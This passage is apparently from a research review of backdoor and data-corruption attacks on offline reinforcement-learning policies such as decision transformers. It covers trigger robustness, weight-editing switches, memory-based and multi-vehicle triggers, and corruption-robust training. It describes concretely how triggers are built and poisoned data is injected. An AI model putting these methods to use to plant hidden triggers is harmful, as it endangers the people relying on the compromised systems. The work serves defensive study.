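A real attacker may not be able to set the trigger's three numbers exactly, for instance because the sensors are noisy. Dai and colleagues multiplied each number by a separate random factor close to 1 and measured the success rate with the all-ones target.

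| Maximum change to each number | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.895 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 1% | 0.895 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 5% | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.777 |

The backdoor weakens gradually, so an attacker doesn't need precise control of the observations. The all-ones target probably makes the attack look more robust than it generally is, because a model that overshoots a target at the edge of the range still hits it.

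Tolerance to noise also has a drawback for the attacker. If values near the trigger set off the backdoor, other patterns that the attacker never intended may set it off too. Dai and colleagues call these pseudo-triggers. They could reveal the backdoor during normal use or let a defender find it without knowing the exact trigger.

### What 0.3% measures

Dai and colleagues give TrojanTO's attack budget as 0.3% of trajectories, compared with 10% for dataset poisoning. They get 0.3% by dividing the ten trajectories by 3,318, the average number in the six datasets. The actual proportion ranges from 0.1% on AntMaze to 1.7% on Kitchen. The mean of the six proportions is 0.7%, which is higher than 0.3% because it gives small datasets the same weight as large ones.

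A larger problem is that the two percentages measure different things. In dataset poisoning, 10% is the share of the victim's training data that the attacker has altered. At that rate, about 6 of the 64 windows in a typical training batch contain the trigger, and the victim's loss treats them like the rest. TrojanTO's threat model doesn't involve the original dataset, so a percentage of that dataset has little meaning. The attacker reuses the same ten trajectories throughout the retraining, and every weight update includes a poisoned copy with its own term in the loss. The poisoned share of what the model trains on during the attack is therefore closer to half.

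An experiment on Hopper shows that the number of trajectories isn't what limits the attack. The results cover the decision transformer and the Decision ConvFormer and are averaged over the three targets.

| Trajectories | Share of the Hopper dataset | ASR | BTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| 36 | 1.1% | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 16% | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 31% | 0.61 | 1.00 |

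Using a hundred times as much data barely changed TrojanTO's attack success rate. It did restore the model's normal performance, as one would expect if ten trajectories are too few to preserve everything the model had learned. The ten-trajectory figure shows that the attacker needs very little data, but it doesn't make TrojanTO thirty times as efficient as dataset poisoning, which needs more poisoned data because the attacker never modifies the model directly.

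### Attacks on other finished policies

The two-part loss works for any network that outputs an action, including the policy network of a value-based learner such as TD3+BC. At deployment that network chooses actions without using the value estimates, so an attacker could retrain it without them. Dai and colleagues attacked only sequence models, so their results show that an attacker can backdoor a trained decision transformer, but not whether this is easier or harder than with another kind of learner.

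*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest comparison. Its attack, InfrectroRL, directly edits the weights of a trained policy and uses no data. The attacked policies played Atari games and were trained with PPO, a common online method that improves a policy through trial and error.

The attack makes one neuron in the first layer respond only to the trigger. The attacker sets the neuron's weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger, then sets each trigger pixel to its highest value if its weight is positive and its lowest if the weight is negative. This makes the neuron's input as large as possible. The attacker then lowers the neuron's bias until only a near-perfect match activates it. Suppose three pixels range from 0 to 1 and have weights of 10, −10 and 10. The trigger is then 1, 0, 1, which gives a weighted sum of 20. With a bias of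 −19.9, the neuron outputs 0.1 for the exact trigger. If the pixels are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted sum is 17, the bias brings it to −2.9, and the neuron outputs 0. One neuron in each later layer amplifies the signal, and the last raises the score of the target action and lowers the scores of the others.

On clean input the switch stays off, and the network behaves as if someone had deleted the neurons along this path. Vyas and colleagues prove an upper bound on the return this loses, and the bound is lower when the deleted connections were weak. Across six games, the edited policies took the target action in at least 99% of triggered cases and kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance.

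These success rates are higher than TrojanTO's, but the task was easier. An Atari policy picks from a short list of buttons, so the attacker only has to give one button the highest score, whereas TrojanTO has to bring up to 24 continuous numbers close to set values. PPO is also neither an offline method nor a purely value-based one. Still, the result shows that lacking a context window doesn't particularly protect a policy from an attacker who can edit its weights. Dai and colleagues suggest direct editing as a next step for their own attack, since it would avoid retraining. Direct editing may be harder in a transformer, because attention mixes information from many timesteps and repeated rescaling of the signals could disturb a finely set switch.

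A fair test would apply the same attack to both families. Researchers could train a decision transformer, a TD3+BC policy and a plain behaviour-cloning policy on the same dataset, then retrain each with the same two-part loss, ten trajectories, number of updates and trigger search. The behaviour-cloning policy imitates actions as the decision transformer does, but it sees only the current state. If it were as easy to backdoor as TD3+BC and the decision transformer were harder, the cause would more likely be the context window than the training objective. The networks should also be of similar size, since a larger one may have more capacity to learn a rare exception without changing its ordinary behaviour.

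## Triggers and effects that extend over several timesteps

Most backdoor tests on decision transformers insert a trigger at one step and score the action at that step. But the model's input includes recent history, so an attack can also extend over several steps. One triggered state might change the model's behaviour for many steps afterwards. An attacker might also repeat the same trigger, or build one from a sequence of events that are each ordinary on their own. *BehaviorGuard* distinguishes instant from sequential triggers, which describes a trigger's form but not how long its effect lasts. Form and duration place different demands on a model's memory.

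### A brief trigger with a lasting effect

Dai and colleagues tested whether a single triggered state could make a model keep taking the target action for several more steps. They used the all-ones target and reported a score that combines attack success and normal performance.

| Steps the action must last after the trigger | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
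| 5 | 0.898 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
| 15 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.973 |

The attack lost little effectiveness as the duration grew. On Walker2d, the 15-step version did better than the 5-step one, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. The test was easy, though, because an action of all ones is among the easiest targets to plant, and repeating one action is simpler than carrying out a series of different ones. Each target action also becomes part of the model's input as a past action, so after the first step the model could continue by copying its previous action.

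The context window limits how long the model can respond to the trigger directly. With a 20-step window, a trigger at step 100 is part of the input for every action from step 100 to step 119. At step 120, the window covers steps 101 to 120 and no longer includes the trigger. The model computes each action only from the tokens in the window and carries nothing else over from earlier steps. Dai and colleagues therefore put the backdoor's maximum duration at fewer than 20 steps.

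The attack may last beyond that limit, because some of the trigger's effects remain after it leaves the window. By step 120, the window contains 19 consecutive target actions, and a model that has learned to continue such a sequence could do so indefinitely. Any reward the agent loses to the attack also keeps the return-to-go higher for the rest of the run, and the robot may still be lying on the floor. The longest test was 15 steps, so it doesn't show whether the target action stops at 20.

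A trigger may directly affect the Decision ConvFormer for only a few steps, even if the context window holds 20, because a small stack of its two-step filters reaches no further back. If the model kept choosing the target action for 15 steps, it would probably be responding to its own earlier actions instead of the trigger.

### The origin in recurrent policies

Backdoors that rely on memory predate the decision transformer. *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) describes one planted in an LSTM, a recurrent network that passes a set of numbers from each step to the next and learns what to keep in them. The agent crossed a grid with holes in it and could see only adjacent squares. It normally went to the user's destination in the top right corner. If a coloured patch appeared in its view for one step, it went to the attacker's destination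 in the top left instead, even though the patch never reappeared.

To train this agent, Yang and colleagues switched between two versions of the task. One always rewarded the agent for reaching the user's destination. In the other, the patch appeared at a random step, and from then on only the attacker's destination earned a reward. On a 19-by-19 grid with 19 holes, the backdoored agent reached the user's destination in 96.2% of runs without the trigger, compared with 99.5% for a clean agent. With the trigger, it reached the attacker's destination in 99.4% of runs.

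The memory appeared to be stored in a few of the network's cells, whose values shifted when the patch appeared and stayed shifted. When the researchers changed these values by hand, the agent switched destination but still avoided the holes. The same cells could shift by accident. On an empty 23-by-23 grid, unlike those in its training, the agent went to the attacker's destination every time without a trigger. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a second trigger to switch the agent back to normal, or delay the change in behaviour until an important decision. Either would make it harder to trace the behaviour to its cause.

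An LSTM has no fixed cut-off, but its memory fades gradually, and *BACKDOORL* puts the limit at hundreds of steps. The attack is therefore designed to make the victim lose quickly. The attacker first trains a losing agent by reversing the game's reward and adding a penalty for every step the game continues. This agent lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than one that did nothing. The trigger is the opponent standing still, and the attacker records games in which a scripted player tries to win until it sees the trigger, then plays to lose. An LSTM trained to imitate these recordings had a win rate 17 to 37 percentage points lower when it met the trigger.

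The last stage is similar to how a decision transformer learns, so an attacker could publish similar recordings as a dataset. Most of the sampled games lasted 60 to 70 steps, much longer than a 20-step context window, so the model would have to keep losing after the trigger had left the window. It might do this by recognising from its recent play that it was already losing. The returns-to-go could interfere, because the recorded losses would normally be labelled with low returns, while the operator would request the return for a win.

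### Showing the trigger repeatedly

An attacker who can present the trigger many times doesn't need the model to retain it. *BAFFLE* compares triggers at regular intervals with triggers in one unbroken block. The table gives the average drop in return for the paper's nine offline learners.

| When the trigger appears | Triggered steps in a 1,000-step run | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
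| Every 50 steps | 20 | 28.3% | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Every 20 steps | 50 | 39.2% | 23.4% | 29.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 100 | 45.8% | 36.2% | 59.9% |
| 5 steps in a row | 5 | 44.2% | 10.5% | 26.0% |
| 10 steps in a row | 10 | 47.8% | 31.3% | 38.2% |
| 20 steps in a row | 20 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 64.7% |

On all three robots, 20 triggered steps in a row did more damage than 100 spread over the run. Memory can't explain this, because these policies compute each action from the current state alone. A walking robot can often recover its balance after one bad action, but not after 20 in a row. A lasting effect on the return is therefore not evidence that the policy retains information about the trigger.

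Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison on their backdoored models. The table gives the average return as a share of a clean model's return.

| When the trigger appears | Dataset poisoning | TrojanTO |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.751 | 0.866 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.619 | 0.398 |
| Every 20 steps | 0.558 | 0.273 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.479 | 0.162 |
| 5 steps in a row | 0.514 | 0.766 |
| 10 steps in a row | 0.558 | 0.018 |
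| 20 steps in a row | 0.484 | 0.018 |

With TrojanTO, five triggered steps in a row reduced the agent's return only slightly, while ten eliminated almost all of it. The robot may be able to regain its balance after five steps of full torque but not after ten, which would explain the sharp threshold. It would also explain why 10 and 20 steps gave identical results, since more triggered steps can't further reduce the return of a robot that has fallen by the tenth.

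The figure of 0.018 depends on when the trigger appeared as well as on the backdoor, because the robot keeps the reward it earned before the trigger. If reward builds up evenly over a 1,000-step run, a robot that falls halfway through still earns about half the normal return. To end up with 1.8%, it would have to stop earning after about 18 steps, so the trigger must have appeared near the start of the run unless the robot lost reward afterwards.

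Some of the damage could come from the false readings themselves rather than the backdoor. *BAFFLE* tests for this by showing its triggers to clean agents, and finds only minor effects. The same control would matter more for TrojanTO, because its tuned trigger values can be close to the simulator's physical limits, and ten such readings in a row might disrupt even a clean decision transformer.

These results support Dai and colleagues' argument that repeated triggered actions can add up to policy-level harm. However, each extra triggered step gives the operator another chance to notice the false readings.

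### Triggers that exist only across several observations

A trigger can also be a relation between observations, so no single observation contains it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested such triggers on a policy that assigns computing jobs to machines in a data centre. The attacker controls training and later poses as an ordinary customer, setting off the backdoor by submitting jobs in a particular pattern.

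One of their triggers covers four consecutive values. The second must be between 2.6 and 3 lower than the first, the third between 90 and 100 higher than the second, and the fourth between 12 and 25 lower than the third. The fourth must also be between 70 and 79 higher than the first. For job sizes, the sequence 155, 152.2, 247, 229 meets these conditions. Job sizes in the experiment averaged 200 with a standard deviation of 20, so each of these values would occur occasionally in normal traffic. A filter that checks one request at a time would be unlikely to reject any of them.

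The victim was a value-based learner with an LSTM, and the attacker replaced each reward r with 1 − r for a set number of steps after the trigger. The four triggers tested spanned four to six requests, and their effects were designed to last three to seven steps. On average, the trigger degraded performance in 97.5% of cases, and the policy kept 97.8% of its normal performance when the trigger was absent. The effects ended at roughly the intended step. Yu and colleagues kept both the triggers and their main effects to at most ten steps because an LSTM needs a larger network and longer training to retain more information.

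Reversing the rewards probably wouldn't work on a decision transformer, but an attacker could instead write bad actions into the records after each pattern. A 20-step window covers six requests, and attention lets the model compare any two of them directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry the earlier values forward. This kind of trigger may therefore suit a decision transformer better, though there seems to be no published test of this.

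### Other cars as the trigger

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in a simulated self-driving car trained with offline RL. The trigger is a manoeuvre by one or more other cars, so an attacker can activate it by driving near the victim, without access to its sensors.

The attacker has access to the training data, for example as an outside firm hired to label it, but doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use. The main experiments use three manoeuvres as triggers. In the simplest, two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side. In another, one car passes while a second overtakes and moves in front. In the third, one car brakes suddenly ahead and to the left while the other overtakes. The attacker wants the victim to respond by turning sharply left or braking hard.

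Plotting each car's path by hand would be slow, so the attacker describes the manoeuvre in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. A formula might require both cars to enter set areas of road ahead of the victim within the same few seconds. A program drives the cars using simple rules for following lanes, overtaking and braking, then scores how well the result fits the formula. A positive score means the manoeuvre satisfies the formula. Otherwise, the program changes the starting positions and speeds and tries again.

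The attacker adds the successful runs to the dataset, replaces the victim's actions after the manoeuvre with the target action, and sets the reward to half the maximum final reward. These runs make up 10% of the data. Limiting the reward is meant to create a strong link to the target action without making the agent overfit to the poisoned examples.

Training with the poisoned runs alone made the victim react to manoeuvres that only resembled the trigger. An agent trained to react when two cars passed also reacted when only one did. Chen, Feng and colleagues therefore added an equal number of near-miss runs, in which the other cars did something similar to the trigger and the victim drove correctly. In tests with near-miss manoeuvres, this reduced the rate at which the agent failed to complete its journey from 78–100% to 0–13%. The real trigger worked as well as before.

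The near misses also help to show that the failures were due to the backdoor and not the traffic. Two nearby cars make driving harder, but the agent coped with similar traffic once it had learned that only the exact manoeuvre counted as the trigger.

Even an exact manoeuvre can occur by chance. In a sample of recorded American traffic, the three patterns made up between 0.065% and 0.13% of passing events. At the higher rate, a car that other vehicles pass 50 times a day would meet the trigger about once every two weeks. That is rare enough for a short road test to miss, but the backdoor would probably activate by accident over months of driving.

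### Comparing the learners

Chen, Feng and colleagues attacked five learners. One was a return-conditioned sequence model, the Constrained Decision Transformer, which has a cost token as well as a return token. The others were behaviour cloning, a safe version of it that copies only low-cost trajectories, BCQ and COptiDICE. BCQ picks the action with the highest estimated value among those that resemble recorded actions. COptiDICE, which they class as a value-regularisation method, estimates which recorded actions a good policy would take within a cost limit.

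The table shows the percentage of journeys that each poisoned agent failed to complete, first with the trigger and then without it. The difference is the increase in percentage points, which measures the backdoor's effect better than the failure rate with the trigger alone, because some of these agents drove poorly even without the trigger.

| Learner | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map | Mean increase |
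|---|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − 15 = 85 | 100 − 33 = 67 | 84 |
| BCQ | 69 − 0 = 69 | 83 − 28 = 55 | 78 − 37 = 41 | 55 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 73 − 15 = 58 | 69 − 32 = 37 | 65 − 34 = 31 | 42 |
| Behaviour cloning, safe data only | 92 − 35 = 57 | 73 − 48 = 25 | 71 − 36 = 35 | 39 |
| Behaviour cloning | 90 − 33 = 57 | 71 − 45 = 26 | 31 − 35 = −4 | 26 |

The trigger raised the Constrained Decision Transformer's failure rate by 31 to 58 points, although the attacker only altered the dataset. The model was less affected than the two value-based learners and about as affected as the safe version of behaviour cloning. This ordering fits the theory that false rewards help an attacker more against value-based learners and add little against learners that imitate.

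The evidence for that ordering is uneven. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so the gap in increase between two learners has a standard error of roughly seven to nine points. COptiDICE's lead over the Constrained Decision Transformer is far too large to be chance, but BCQ's lead of 11, 18 and 10 points could be. Retraining might also produce different agents. The paper swaps some of COptiDICE's medium and hard results between tables, so the trend from medium to hard is also unreliable.

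The gap in return under the trigger is wider. With the trigger present, the Constrained Decision Transformer kept 50% to 65% of the reward it earned without the trigger, compared with 16% to 36% for BCQ and 2% to 19% for COptiDICE. Since most of the reward comes from moving forward, the Constrained Decision Transformer must usually have driven further before it failed. It may have reacted to the trigger later or more weakly.

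On the hard map, the trigger had no visible effect on behaviour cloning but raised the failure rate of its safe version by 35 percentage points, so a single result should not be given too much weight. The safe version's filter may have strengthened the trigger's effect. The poisoned trajectories pass the filter because they are short and have low costs, while many normal trajectories don't pass. If a dataset has 100 poisoned and 900 normal trajectories and the filter removes half of the normal ones, the poisoned share rises from 10% to 18%.

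### Why the sequence model was less affected

Chen, Feng and colleagues suspect that the Constrained Decision Transformer resisted the attack because it samples its actions from a distribution, so it might take an action other than the target when the trigger appears.

This explanation seems incomplete. If the model had learned the backdoor fully, the distribution would be centred on a sharp left turn. Random draws would make the turn a little wider or tighter at each step, and these variations would tend to cancel out. Variations large enough to save the car should also disrupt ordinary driving, but without the trigger, the model's failure rates on the medium and hard maps were similar to BCQ's.

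Liu and colleagues, who designed the model, also trained a deterministic version that always outputs one action. It earned slightly more reward than the standard version but broke its safety limits more often. Poisoning both versions with the same data would test whether randomness protects the model. If it does, the deterministic version should fail much more often when the trigger appears.

The decision transformer's returns-to-go may also explain its resistance to the attack. The poisoned trajectories are much shorter than the normal ones and have lower total rewards, so their target actions mostly appear with returns-to-go well below what an operator would normally request. BCQ and COptiDICE don't take returns-to-go as input, so this mismatch couldn't protect them. An attacker could test this explanation by raising the poisoned trajectories' returns to the level the operator is likely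 to request.

The model's training data may also have diluted the poison. Liu and colleagues handle impossible requests, such as a high return with almost no cost, by adding copies of the best safe trajectories labelled with those requests. Adding 500 clean copies to a dataset of 1,000 trajectories, 100 of them poisoned, would lower the poisoned share from 10% to 6.7%. The copies would also teach the model to drive well when given ambitious requests. If this is what protected the model, an ordinary decision transformer wouldn't have the same protection.

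### Does the trigger need memory?

The driving attack can work on models without a context window, even though the manoeuvre takes several seconds. BCQ, COptiDICE and behaviour cloning choose actions from the current state alone, so they can't have recognised the manoeuvre as a sequence, but all three learned to respond to it on at least some maps.

The policies probably responded to how the trigger ends. When two cars have just passed, one on each side, the sensors register them at similar distances ahead. That arrangement is rare enough to serve as a trigger by itself. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin et al., 2026) makes the general point that a policy needs no explicit history to respond to a long trigger if the state already encodes whether the trigger has occurred.

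An unsuccessful experiment by Chen, Feng and colleagues supports this reading. They tried to make speed part of the trigger, so that two cars would set off the backdoor only if they passed at 60 miles per hour. The agent reacted at speeds from 25 to 80, even after they added near-miss examples at other speeds. The victim's state includes its distance from nearby cars but not their speeds. A policy that sees only one state can't work out their speeds, because that takes distances from at least two moments. A decision transformer sees a sequence of states, so it might be able to learn this more precise trigger.

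The comparison between learners therefore gives no evidence that a context window makes a model easier or harder to backdoor. Yu and colleagues' job-size pattern depends much more on history, but they tested it only on a recurrent policy.

A better experiment would use two sequences that end in the same state. For example, car A passes before car B in one and after it in the other, and both cars finish in the same positions at the same speeds. The poisoned data would contain the target action only after A passes first. A policy that sees just the final state would respond the same way to both orders, so any difference would have to come from memory.

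Researchers could then train decision transformers with windows of 1, 5 and 20 steps on the same data, and vary the delay between the manoeuvre and the target action. If the window limits the attack, success should drop sharply once the delay is long enough that the first car's pass falls outside the window. Some of the models should receive no past actions or returns-to-go. Otherwise, a model could steer slightly differently after seeing the cars pass in one order and later infer the order from that difference, which would hide the drop.

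The experiment would also need a behaviour-cloning policy and a value-based learner that receive the last 20 states, so that they have as much history as the largest decision transformer but different training objectives. If all three learned the trigger equally well, history would be enough to explain the vulnerability. If the decision transformer learned it better or worse than the other two, the cause would more likely be its objective, its returns-to-go or its architecture.

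## Experiments with corrupted data that contains no trigger

Few backdoor experiments compare a decision transformer with a value-based learner under the same conditions, but studies of corrupted data do so more often. These studies damage part of a dataset without adding a trigger, train several learners on it, and measure the returns they earn in a normal environment. Decision transformers do well in these tests, especially when data are scarce. Much of this is weak evidence about backdoors, however, because a learner can ignore random errors and still learn a consistent trigger.

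### The comparison on small datasets

Xu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the states, actions or rewards in nine datasets. Three were "medium-replay" recordings of the walking and hopping robots, cut to a tenth of their trajectories. Three came from Kitchen, where one complete dataset has only 19 trajectories. The other three, with 50 trajectories each, show a robot hand opening a door, hammering a nail and moving an object.

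Random corruption shifts each number in a chosen state or action by up to one standard deviation in either direction. It replaces a chosen reward with a random number between −30 and 30. Adversarial corruption keeps state and action shifts within the same limits, but uses a value-based learner trained on clean data to find the shift that most reduces the estimated value. For rewards, it reverses the sign.

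The table gives mean scores on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play. RIQL is a value-based learner designed for corrupted data.

| Corruption | Decision transformer | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 46.0 | 27.2 | 25.4 | 2.8 |
| Random, actions | 38.5 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 4.7 |
| Random, rewards | 50.9 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 3.8 |
| Random, mean | 45.1 | 31.1 | 29.3 | 3.8 |
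| Adversarial, states | 48.4 | 31.2 | 32.0 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, actions | 22.1 | 6.3 | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial, rewards | 54.7 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial, mean | 41.7 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 3.0 |

The decision transformer has the highest score in every row, but CQL's low scores probably have little to do with corruption. On the robot-hand tasks, CQL scored between −0.3 and 0.2 whichever element was corrupted. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a generative model to repair corrupted datasets, and CQL still scored about zero on these tasks after the repair. CQL probably can't learn these tasks from 50 trajectories, with or without corruption.

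### Why altered actions do the most harm

The decision transformer's one severe weakness is to adversarially altered actions, and its loss function explains why. When the model can't tell similar situations apart, it predicts the average of the actions recorded in them. Random shifts in those actions mostly cancel out because they are as likely to be up as down, but adversarial shifts in similar situations tend to go in the same direction, so they move the average. If the correct action is 0.2 and the attacker changes 30% of the recorded actions to −0.3, the average falls to 0.05, and adding more data with the same proportion of altered actions won't correct it.

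Behaviour cloning has the same weakness and falls from 26.6 to 6.3. RIQL falls less, from 28.0 to 19.2, perhaps because it doesn't copy all actions equally. It builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates how much better or worse each recorded action is than the average for its state. This difference is the action's advantage, A. IQL then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each a weight of

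exp(β · A)

With β at 3, IQL gives a weight of 4.5 to an action with an advantage of 0.5 and a weight of 0.22 to one with an advantage of −0.5. If its value estimates are accurate, it therefore gives little weight to actions that an adversary chose for their low value.

Corrupted states are inputs to the decision transformer, so they do less harm. If 30% of states are corrupted, a 20-step window contains six of them on average, but the other 14 still indicate what the robot is doing. Corrupted rewards do even less harm. If 30% of rewards change sign, a trajectory that earned 3,000 gets a return-to-go label of about 1,200 and one that earned 1,000 gets about 400, so the better trajectory still has the higher label.

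### Objective or architecture?

The decision transformer differs from RIQL in its training objective, its network and its access to history, and any of these could explain its higher scores. To separate these factors, Xu and colleagues replaced the policy networks of RIQL and UWMSG, another value-based learner, with transformers and left the value networks unchanged. RIQL improved considerably, especially on the robot-hand tasks, but UWMSG didn't improve. So RIQL's low scores were partly due to its original policy network, which was small and took only the current state as input.

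In other tests of the decision transformer, a longer history helped on Kitchen, where the return-to-go mattered little. On the walking and hopping robots, the return-to-go mattered more and a longer history did not help. Adding transformer layers helped on both groups of tasks.

Behaviour cloning is also a weaker baseline than it seems, because it copies good and bad trajectories alike. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) trained a small network to imitate only the best tenth of trajectories. On clean data with all the reward moved to the last step, it averaged 78.2, compared with 75.4 for the decision transformer and 38.7 for ordinary behaviour cloning. A similar filter might close much of the gap on corrupted data, but the corruption studies described here don't include one.

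### Robust Decision Transformer

Xu and colleagues also designed a version of the decision transformer for corrupted data. Robust Decision Transformer predicts rewards as well as actions and makes three further changes:

- **Embedding dropout.** During training, it sets a random 10% or 20% of the numbers in each token's vector to zero, so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one feature.
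- **Gaussian weighting.** It multiplies the loss on each label by exp(−β · δ²), where δ is the model's current error on that label. The model thus learns less from labels it finds surprising.
- **Iterative correction.** Halfway through training, it starts to replace actions or rewards on which the error is unusually large with its own predictions, and recalculates the returns-to-go if rewards change.

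Together they raised the mean score from 45.1 to 57.8 under random corruption and from 41.7 to 54.3 under adversarial corruption. The biggest gain was on adversarially altered actions, where the score rose from 22.1 to 45.3. Gaussian weighting seemed to contribute most. By the time correction began, 80% to 90% of the actions it flagged were corrupted.

The researchers knew what they had corrupted, which made correction easier. They corrected actions only when actions had been corrupted, and rewards only when rewards had been corrupted. Someone who downloads a suspicious dataset wouldn't know which to correct. The method also never repairs states, because predicting them accurately proved too difficult.

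### RIQL and the opposite result

The decision transformer scored well below RIQL in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). The study used the complete medium-replay datasets for the three walking and hopping robots. RIQL scored 60.0 under random corruption and 56.2 under adversarial corruption, while the decision transformer scored 46.0 and 42.7.

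RIQL makes three changes to IQL. It rescales the states so that large numbers don't dominate. It replaces the squared error in value learning with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors and so limits the influence of extreme Bellman targets. It also trains several value networks and uses an estimate near the low end of their range. The networks disagree more about corrupted examples, so this lowers their estimated value and the policy copies them less.

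The amount of data explains part of the conflict between the two studies. Xu and colleagues repeated their random-corruption tests on the complete datasets for the same three robots. The table compares those results with the averages for the reduced datasets.

| Corrupted element | Decision transformer, 10% of data | RIQL, 10% of data | Decision transformer, all data | RIQL, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
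| States | 20.1 | 9.7 | 42.1 | 22.7 |
| Actions | 19.3 | 12.8 | 52.4 | 57.8 |
| Rewards | 24.2 | 18.6 | 52.3 | 60.4 |

With ten times as much data, RIQL overtakes the decision transformer when actions or rewards are corrupted. In a small dataset, errors can spread backwards through a value-based learner's chain of estimates. More data helps average out those errors, so the learner can benefit from its ability to judge actions. RIQL might have done better still with longer training. It trained for 1,000 rounds here and 3,000 in the earlier study, and its learning curve suggested that 1,000 wasn't enough for the complete datasets.

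The results for corrupted states also depend on how the researchers store the data. Value-based learners train on a state and the one that follows it. Yang and colleagues corrupted these in separate tests, each affecting 30% of the examples. Xu and colleagues corrupted states within whole trajectories, where each state is also the next state of the step before, so the same corruption rate leaves 51% of examples with at least one corrupted state. This is a realistic form of corruption, but it makes the test harder for RIQL.

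The largest discrepancy is in the decision transformer's scores under random action corruption, and the amount of data doesn't explain it. In the earlier study, the decision transformer averaged 20.7 under this corruption and RIQL averaged 72.7, which accounts for 13 of the 14 points between them in the overall random-corruption result. Xu and colleagues describe the same corruption of the same complete datasets, but their decision transformer scored 59.0 on Walker2d and 63.2 on Hopper, where the earlier study's scores were 10.3 and 15.5.

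The reason is unclear, but the later figures look more plausible because random shifts in the earlier study did almost as much damage on these two robots as adversarial ones, which is surprising if random errors cancel out. Using the later action scores would raise the decision transformer's average in the earlier study from 46.0 to 53.9, still below RIQL's.

Small datasets do not always favour the decision transformer. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) found in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, with clean data, CQL reached its best score with about the top 5% of trajectories, while the decision transformer needed about 20%. When they trained on the worst trajectories in medium-replay data, the decision transformer learned faster than CQL. They rated both as fairly robust to added random actions. The decision transformer's advantage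 may therefore depend on the data being both scarce and poor.

Yang and colleagues also ran tests in mazes, where the decision transformer scored zero under every kind of corruption and RIQL averaged 34.5. Without scores on clean data, these results don't show that corruption caused the failure. Reaching the goal may require combining parts of different trajectories, which Omori and colleagues list as a known weakness of decision transformers.

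### Later comparisons

More recent work mostly supports the decision transformer's advantage on small or mixed datasets. Liu and colleagues tested 12 datasets, six of them reduced. When states, actions and rewards were all randomly corrupted, the decision transformer scored 32.7 and RIQL scored 22.9. With adversarial corruption of all three, they scored 47.8 and 27.5. For randomly corrupted states, the decision transformer and RIQL scores match Xu and colleagues' wherever the tasks overlap, so those results aren't independent confirmation.

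Robust Decision Transformer was less reliable in these tests. It scored 41.7 when all three elements were adversarially corrupted, six points below the ordinary Decision Transformer. About two-thirds of the difference came from one task, moving an object with the robot hand, where it scored 4.7 and the ordinary version scored 54.5.

Value-based learners can also improve without a new architecture. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) changed only how IQL trains its value network, favouring weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. This raised IQL's score from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption. Under random corruption, ordinary IQL did as well as RIQL. A comparison between families of learners therefore depends heavily on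 which learner represents each family.

The type of random damage also matters. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20% to 40% of actions with completely random ones instead of shifting them. These errors don't cancel out around the correct action. If the random actions average zero, replacing 40% of the actions lowers the prediction of a learner that copies the average from 0.5 to 0.3. The paper's method, DriftQL, did best at every level on a cube task, but on a maze task it overtook a rival method, ReBRAC, only at 40%.

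### From random errors to triggers

A backdoor differs from random corruption because the same pattern always accompanies the same action. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar steps with a correct action of 0.2. If random shifts of up to 0.5 affect 30 of them, their average action typically changes by less than 0.02. If an attacker instead adds a trigger to 10 steps and changes their action to 1, a model that recognises the trigger can fit all 100 labels perfectly by outputting 1 when the trigger appears and 0.2 otherwise. A model that is better at finding patterns in noisy data may also be better at learning the backdoor.

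The usual measure of robustness to corruption wouldn't detect a backdoor. Researchers test the trained policy in a normal environment, where the trigger never appears, so a policy that fails only when triggered scores as well as a clean one. The poisoned agents in *BAFFLE* would have counted as highly robust in a corruption study, since they lost little return without the trigger.

Even without a trigger, a method's average score can be misleading about how much performance it loses to corrupted data. In the random-corruption tests by Yang and colleagues, behaviour cloning produced a worse policy than RIQL, scoring 23.7 against 60.0, but it was more robust in that it lost only 0.4% of its clean performance, compared with 17.0% for RIQL.

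Xu and colleagues came closer to a backdoor test when they also added noise to the states at deployment. The ordinary decision transformer and RIQL both got much worse as the noise increased. But this noise had no planned connection to the corruption in the training data, so the experiment measured sensitivity to bad readings. A backdoor test has to present the model with the exact pattern from training.

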